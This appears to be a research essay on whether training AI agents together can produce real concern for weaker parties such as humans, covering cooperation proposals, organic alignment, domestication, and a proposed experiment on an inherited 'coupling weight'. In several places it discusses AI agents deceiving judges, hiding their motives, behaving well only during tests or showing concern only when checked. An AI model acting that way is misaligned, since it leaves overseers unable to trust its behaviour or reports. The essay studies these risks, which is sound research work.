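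The plan also divides agents into those that can be copied, which stand for AI systems, and those that cannot, which stand for humans. Whenever an uncopyable agent dies, every agent loses reward. A commenter replies that if the penalty is small enough that an agent can still gain by killing, agents may learn to "behave altruistically unless you can find an opportunity to gain utility". The commenter expects a steady number of rogues, some of which escape punishment, much as human societies have a steady amount of crime. The proposal's author agrees, but thinks this outcome could be better than any other that seems plausible.

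"Cooperate" and "respect" also need definitions. A game can have separate buttons for cooperating and defecting, but a real assistant can do a half-hearted job or merely look helpful. The penalty covers only death, so an agent would not be penalized for keeping an uncopyable agent alive but hungry, like the rationed hen. The author relies on a general bias towards cooperation to prevent other harms. The commenter asks why it would prevent them if an agent has plenty of others to cooperate with, and whether an AI would count ants as agents. Letting agents judge one another would avoid the need for a definition, but it would reward an agent for convincing its judges, even by deception.

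Reciprocity gives an agent no reason to help those that can never repay it. A designer could add such agents to the training world and have stronger agents punish any agent that mistreats them. This would protect the helpless agents for as long as a stronger agent was watching.

### Organic alignment

Softmax, the lab behind the 2026 version of Daycare, hopes agents will come to share goals by learning together. Softmax's *Align to flourish* (2025) defines organic alignment as individuals that depend on one another adopting their group's flourishing as a common goal. The main example is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different work but both serve the organism. Softmax plans to train small groups of agents until they align, treat each group as a larger agent, and repeat the process until the agents can align with humans. It argues that control from above works best when an AI is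 weak and less well as the AI becomes more capable than whoever gives the orders.

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) applies this idea to language models. In a popular online poll, everyone survives if more than half press blue, and otherwise only those who pressed red survive. Models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned for longer more often chose red, which is safe whatever the others do. Agarwal treats the pattern as inconclusive because small changes in wording alter the answers, but suspects that training on mathematics and code teaches models to treat other people's choices as fixed. As a remedy, Agarwal proposes reinforcement learning in social worlds where bargaining, reputation and trust have real effects. Softmax now runs leagues of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents.

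The comparison with cells leaves out much of what makes cells in a body cooperate. Most of them descend from one fertilised egg, so they are nearly genetically identical, and most can pass on their genes only by helping the body reproduce. Neither is true of humans and AI systems. A group can also flourish without every member flourishing. A healthy body constantly sheds skin cells, and in the simulation by Abrantes and colleagues, old agents helped their families by being eaten.

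A shared interest is also fragile if attack is easier than defence. If one agent in a thousand can do damage that the others cannot prevent, aligning the others will not protect the group. Bodies have immune systems partly because some cells multiply at the expense of the rest. Agarwal acknowledges cancer as a failure of this kind, along with slavery and factory farming, and warns that agents might get better at hiding their motives in an arms race. The reply to these concerns is that a world of many AI agents may be coming anyway, and that relying on one very powerful system would leave only one chance to align it. Factory farming is the most worrying of these failures for a weaker agent, because it can happen even when the stronger agents cooperate with each other.

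### Humans as the domesticators

Müller (2022), in *Domesticating Artificial Intelligence*, argues that humans should align AI much as they aligned dogs. A dog can learn not to bite the postman without understanding why biting is wrong. Müller calls this moral competence and contrasts it with moral agency, which requires the ability to question rules and act for the right reasons. On this view, AI systems can have only moral competence, so people should train them to follow rules and remain responsible for what the systems do. Müller also argues that people should be more cautious with systems that act more independently or whose users are more vulnerable, and should ban some of these systems, as they ban dangerous animals.

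Müller also holds that AI systems have no wellbeing, so humans may take all the benefits of the relationship. This is domestication by control, and it doesn't require that both parties gain or that the AI care about anyone. Not needing the AI to care is an advantage if nobody knows how to train concern. But the approach depends on people keeping control over which systems they copy and retrain, which means avoiding the loss of leverage that Mohseni describes.

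Dogs may also be easier to select for good behaviour than AI systems. A dog cannot work out that a breeder is watching and behave well in order to be bred, whereas an AI might behave well only during tests. In a later talk, *AI Agents and the Hard Problem of Moral Normativity*, Müller discusses agents that pretend to share human values and concludes that their moral competence is "fickle". Müller now suggests that safety requires "normatively constituted" agents, which seems to require more than training good behaviour.

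### What helping can reveal

If any of these approaches worked, the AI would behave helpfully, but the behaviour would not show why. Suppose that helping costs a stronger agent *C*, brings it a return of *B* now or later, and is worth *E* to the weaker agent. With a coupling weight *w*, the stronger agent should help if

$$B + wE > C$$

In the original feeding example, *B* alone exceeded *C*, so the weight made no difference. Watching for longer may not show whether an agent is selfish, because if the return is always half of what the weaker agent gains, a selfish agent behaves exactly like one that expects no return and has a coupling weight of 0.5.

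An experimenter can separate the two by changing *B* while keeping *E* the same. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that they could reliably distinguish an agent's own wants from its altruism by placing it in different groups. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) recommends similar changes for language models. If cooperation becomes less useful to a model but the model cooperates as much as before, this counts against an instrumental explanation, unless some other change cancelled the effect.

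Raising the cost of helping until the agent stops shows how large its concern is. With *B* at 0 and *E* at 6, an agent that helps until the cost reaches 3 has a coupling weight of 0.5.

### Habit and further learning

The result also depends on whether the agent is still learning. If its policy is frozen, meaning its network no longer changes, the agent may keep helping indefinitely. Further training should end unrewarded help, but a strong habit fades slowly because the agent rarely tries not helping and so rarely learns what it would gain by stopping.

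For a very simple learner that helps with probability *p*, the expected speed of this change is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. A learner that helps 99% of the time therefore starts to change about 80 times more slowly than one that helps 90% of the time. To avoid mistaking a slow learner for a caring one, an experimenter should also train agents whose reward includes no concern for weaker agents, and wait until those agents stop helping.

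To find out whether concern can arise without a designer adding it, the reward itself has to be able to change.

### An experiment with an inherited coupling weight

Each day a stronger agent can give a weaker one a meal. The price varies at random between 0 and 20 units of food, and the meal is worth 6 to the weaker agent. The weaker agent follows a fixed program. Three conditions can each be on or off, which makes eight groups:

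- **Dependence:** a fed partner gathers 5 units for the stronger agent the same day.
- **Retaliation:** an unfed partner destroys 5 units of the stronger agent's food the same day.
- **Role swapping:** the two trade places every 50 days, and the partner then returns each meal exactly 50 days after receiving it.

Each group has 20 separate populations. The agents learn during their lives, with a discount factor of 0.95 per day. Those that end up with the most food for themselves leave the most offspring. The offspring start with untrained networks but inherit their parent's coupling weight, with a small random change. This weight applies to the weaker agent's meals and starts at zero. For comparison, the experimenter also trains some agents with the weight fixed at 0 and others with it fixed at 0.5.

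After many generations, the experimenter turns off all three conditions, so the stronger agent no longer gains anything by feeding the weaker one. The main measurements are how much food the stronger agent gives up per day and the most it will give up to feed the weaker agent. The experimenter takes them once with frozen policies, once after the agents with a fixed weight of 0 have stopped feeding, and once after many more generations of selection.

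On some test days, the weaker agent has already eaten and gains nothing from another meal. An agent concerned about its partner's condition should learn not to feed it on those days. As in Sanyal's lesion tests, setting the inherited weight to zero should also make the agent stop feeding its partner once it has had time to relearn.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The inherited weight should rise in the groups with dependence if mutual need creates shared goals, as Softmax's account suggests. It should rise in the groups with role swapping if agents come to respect others because they may one day be the weaker party themselves, which is the hope behind the forum proposal. If agents help only because they fear retaliation, their help should fade once the weaker agent can no longer retaliate.

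The payoffs themselves suggest which weights selection should favour. Dependence and retaliation each make a meal worth 5 to the stronger agent on the same day. A selfish agent learns to pay up to that amount, and an agent with a positive weight pays too much and leaves fewer offspring. With role swapping, the return of 6 comes 50 days later, and the learner counts it as only 0.46. A selfish learner therefore turns down most of the exchanges that would leave it better off. A coupling weight makes up for this impatience, and the best weight is

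$$w = 1 - \gamma^{50} = 1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

| Conditions during training | Weight that selection favours | Highest price paid in training | Highest price after relearning with no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependence | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Retaliation | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Role swapping | 0.92 | 6 | 5.5 |
| All three | 0.92 | 16 | 5.5 |

Agents with frozen policies should keep feeding their partners about as much as they did in training, so an agent trained with dependence would at first seem almost as caring as one trained with role swapping. After relearning, only agents from groups with role swapping should still feed a partner that can never help them in return. That would be final concern, even though it evolved because it benefited the agents that had it. Further selection should then remove it, since feeding the partner now only loses them food. If the weight on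 the partner rose under dependence alone, this calculation would have missed something and Softmax would have evidence for its view.

In this design, concern evolves as a substitute for foresight. At a discount factor of 0.999, selection would favour a weight of only 0.05, and the agent would give up just 0.3 for its partner's meal after relearning. This is a problem for plans that rely on role swapping to make very capable agents kind, because such agents may also be far-sighted. Letting the discount factor evolve too would show whether populations become patient instead of concerned.

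### Testing with unfamiliar partners

A stronger agent might learn to suit one programmed partner and treat any other badly. The Melting Pot suite, which includes Daycare, tests for this problem. Researchers can train agents as much as they like in one of its more than 50 worlds, then test them, without further learning, alongside pre-built agents that were not used in training. The trained agents are the majority in some of the suite's more than 250 test scenarios and the minority in others.

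In one scenario, four visitors that prefer red berries join twelve agents that plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates, so the visitors do better by accepting green than by fighting for red.

Agapiou and colleagues score the trained agents by their own average reward. On their usual scale, 0 is the reward of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the reward of an agent trained directly on the scenario. Agents trained to raise the whole group's reward scored lower on average than selfish ones, but in Cleanup they were the only ones that did significantly better than chance. The scale can be misleading, because in Coins random agents did so badly that all the trained ones appeared successful, although none had learned to cooperate.

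A test of concern should instead score the weaker agents' reward. Agapiou and colleagues treat this as a secondary measure and think it may indicate how trained agents would affect humans. A score of 0 could mean that the weaker agents get as much reward as they would with no stronger agent present, and a score of 1 that they get as much as they would with one trained only to serve them. If those rewards were 4 and 10, a stronger agent that left them with 7 would score 0.5, and one that left them with 2 would be exploiting them and would score −0.33.

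The unfamiliar partners should differ in how they show hunger, whether they resist and whether they can ever return the help. Melting Pot's tests use frozen policies, so they can show whether kindness extends to strangers but not whether it would survive further training. To test that, the experimenter would have to let copies of the agents keep learning among the strangers.

### From small agents to language models

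Small simulated agents start with no knowledge, but language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about kindness and selfishness. So a result from one may not hold for the other.

Language models already make some sacrifices for one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 met its criteria for regard in 38% of cases and other models in 27% to 32%. Claude helped more when the other model expressed more distress and when helping required less sacrifice, as we would expect if its concern were genuine. But its help also changed with how the researchers labelled the recipient and how the user described the research. These details don't change what the recipient needs, so at least part of the behaviour is a response to how the situation was presented.

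To show that game training adds concern, an experimenter would need to compare the trained model with the same model before training, and with a copy that had as much training on tasks without partners. The trained model would have to give up more than either of them for weaker parties outside the games, such as a customer who will never return or an animal that a plan would harm. It should still do so when nothing suggests that it is being tested, and when the recipient is given a different label but has the same need.

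*Alignment Propagation*, by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, proposes training one language model to cooperate and letting the behaviour spread to untrained models as they interact. The two settings are a social dilemma with group discussion and a world where agents compete for resources. This could reduce the training needed for cooperation, but it would not show why the models cooperate, because they may copy the behaviour only because it works.

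The concern would also have to survive further training. Developers could train the model on coding or business tasks in which considerate choices earn no reward, then measure again how much it gives up for others. Large models may acquire aims that nobody wrote into their reward, so concern could last longer in them than in a small agent. They could instead learn to show concern only when someone is checking.

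Finally, the experimenter would have to repeat the measurements on more capable models, because the coupling weight that humans need in Mohseni's model can grow with capability. If a model gives up an hour of computing when the hour is worth little, the experimenter should offer it the same choice when the hour is worth a hundred times as much.
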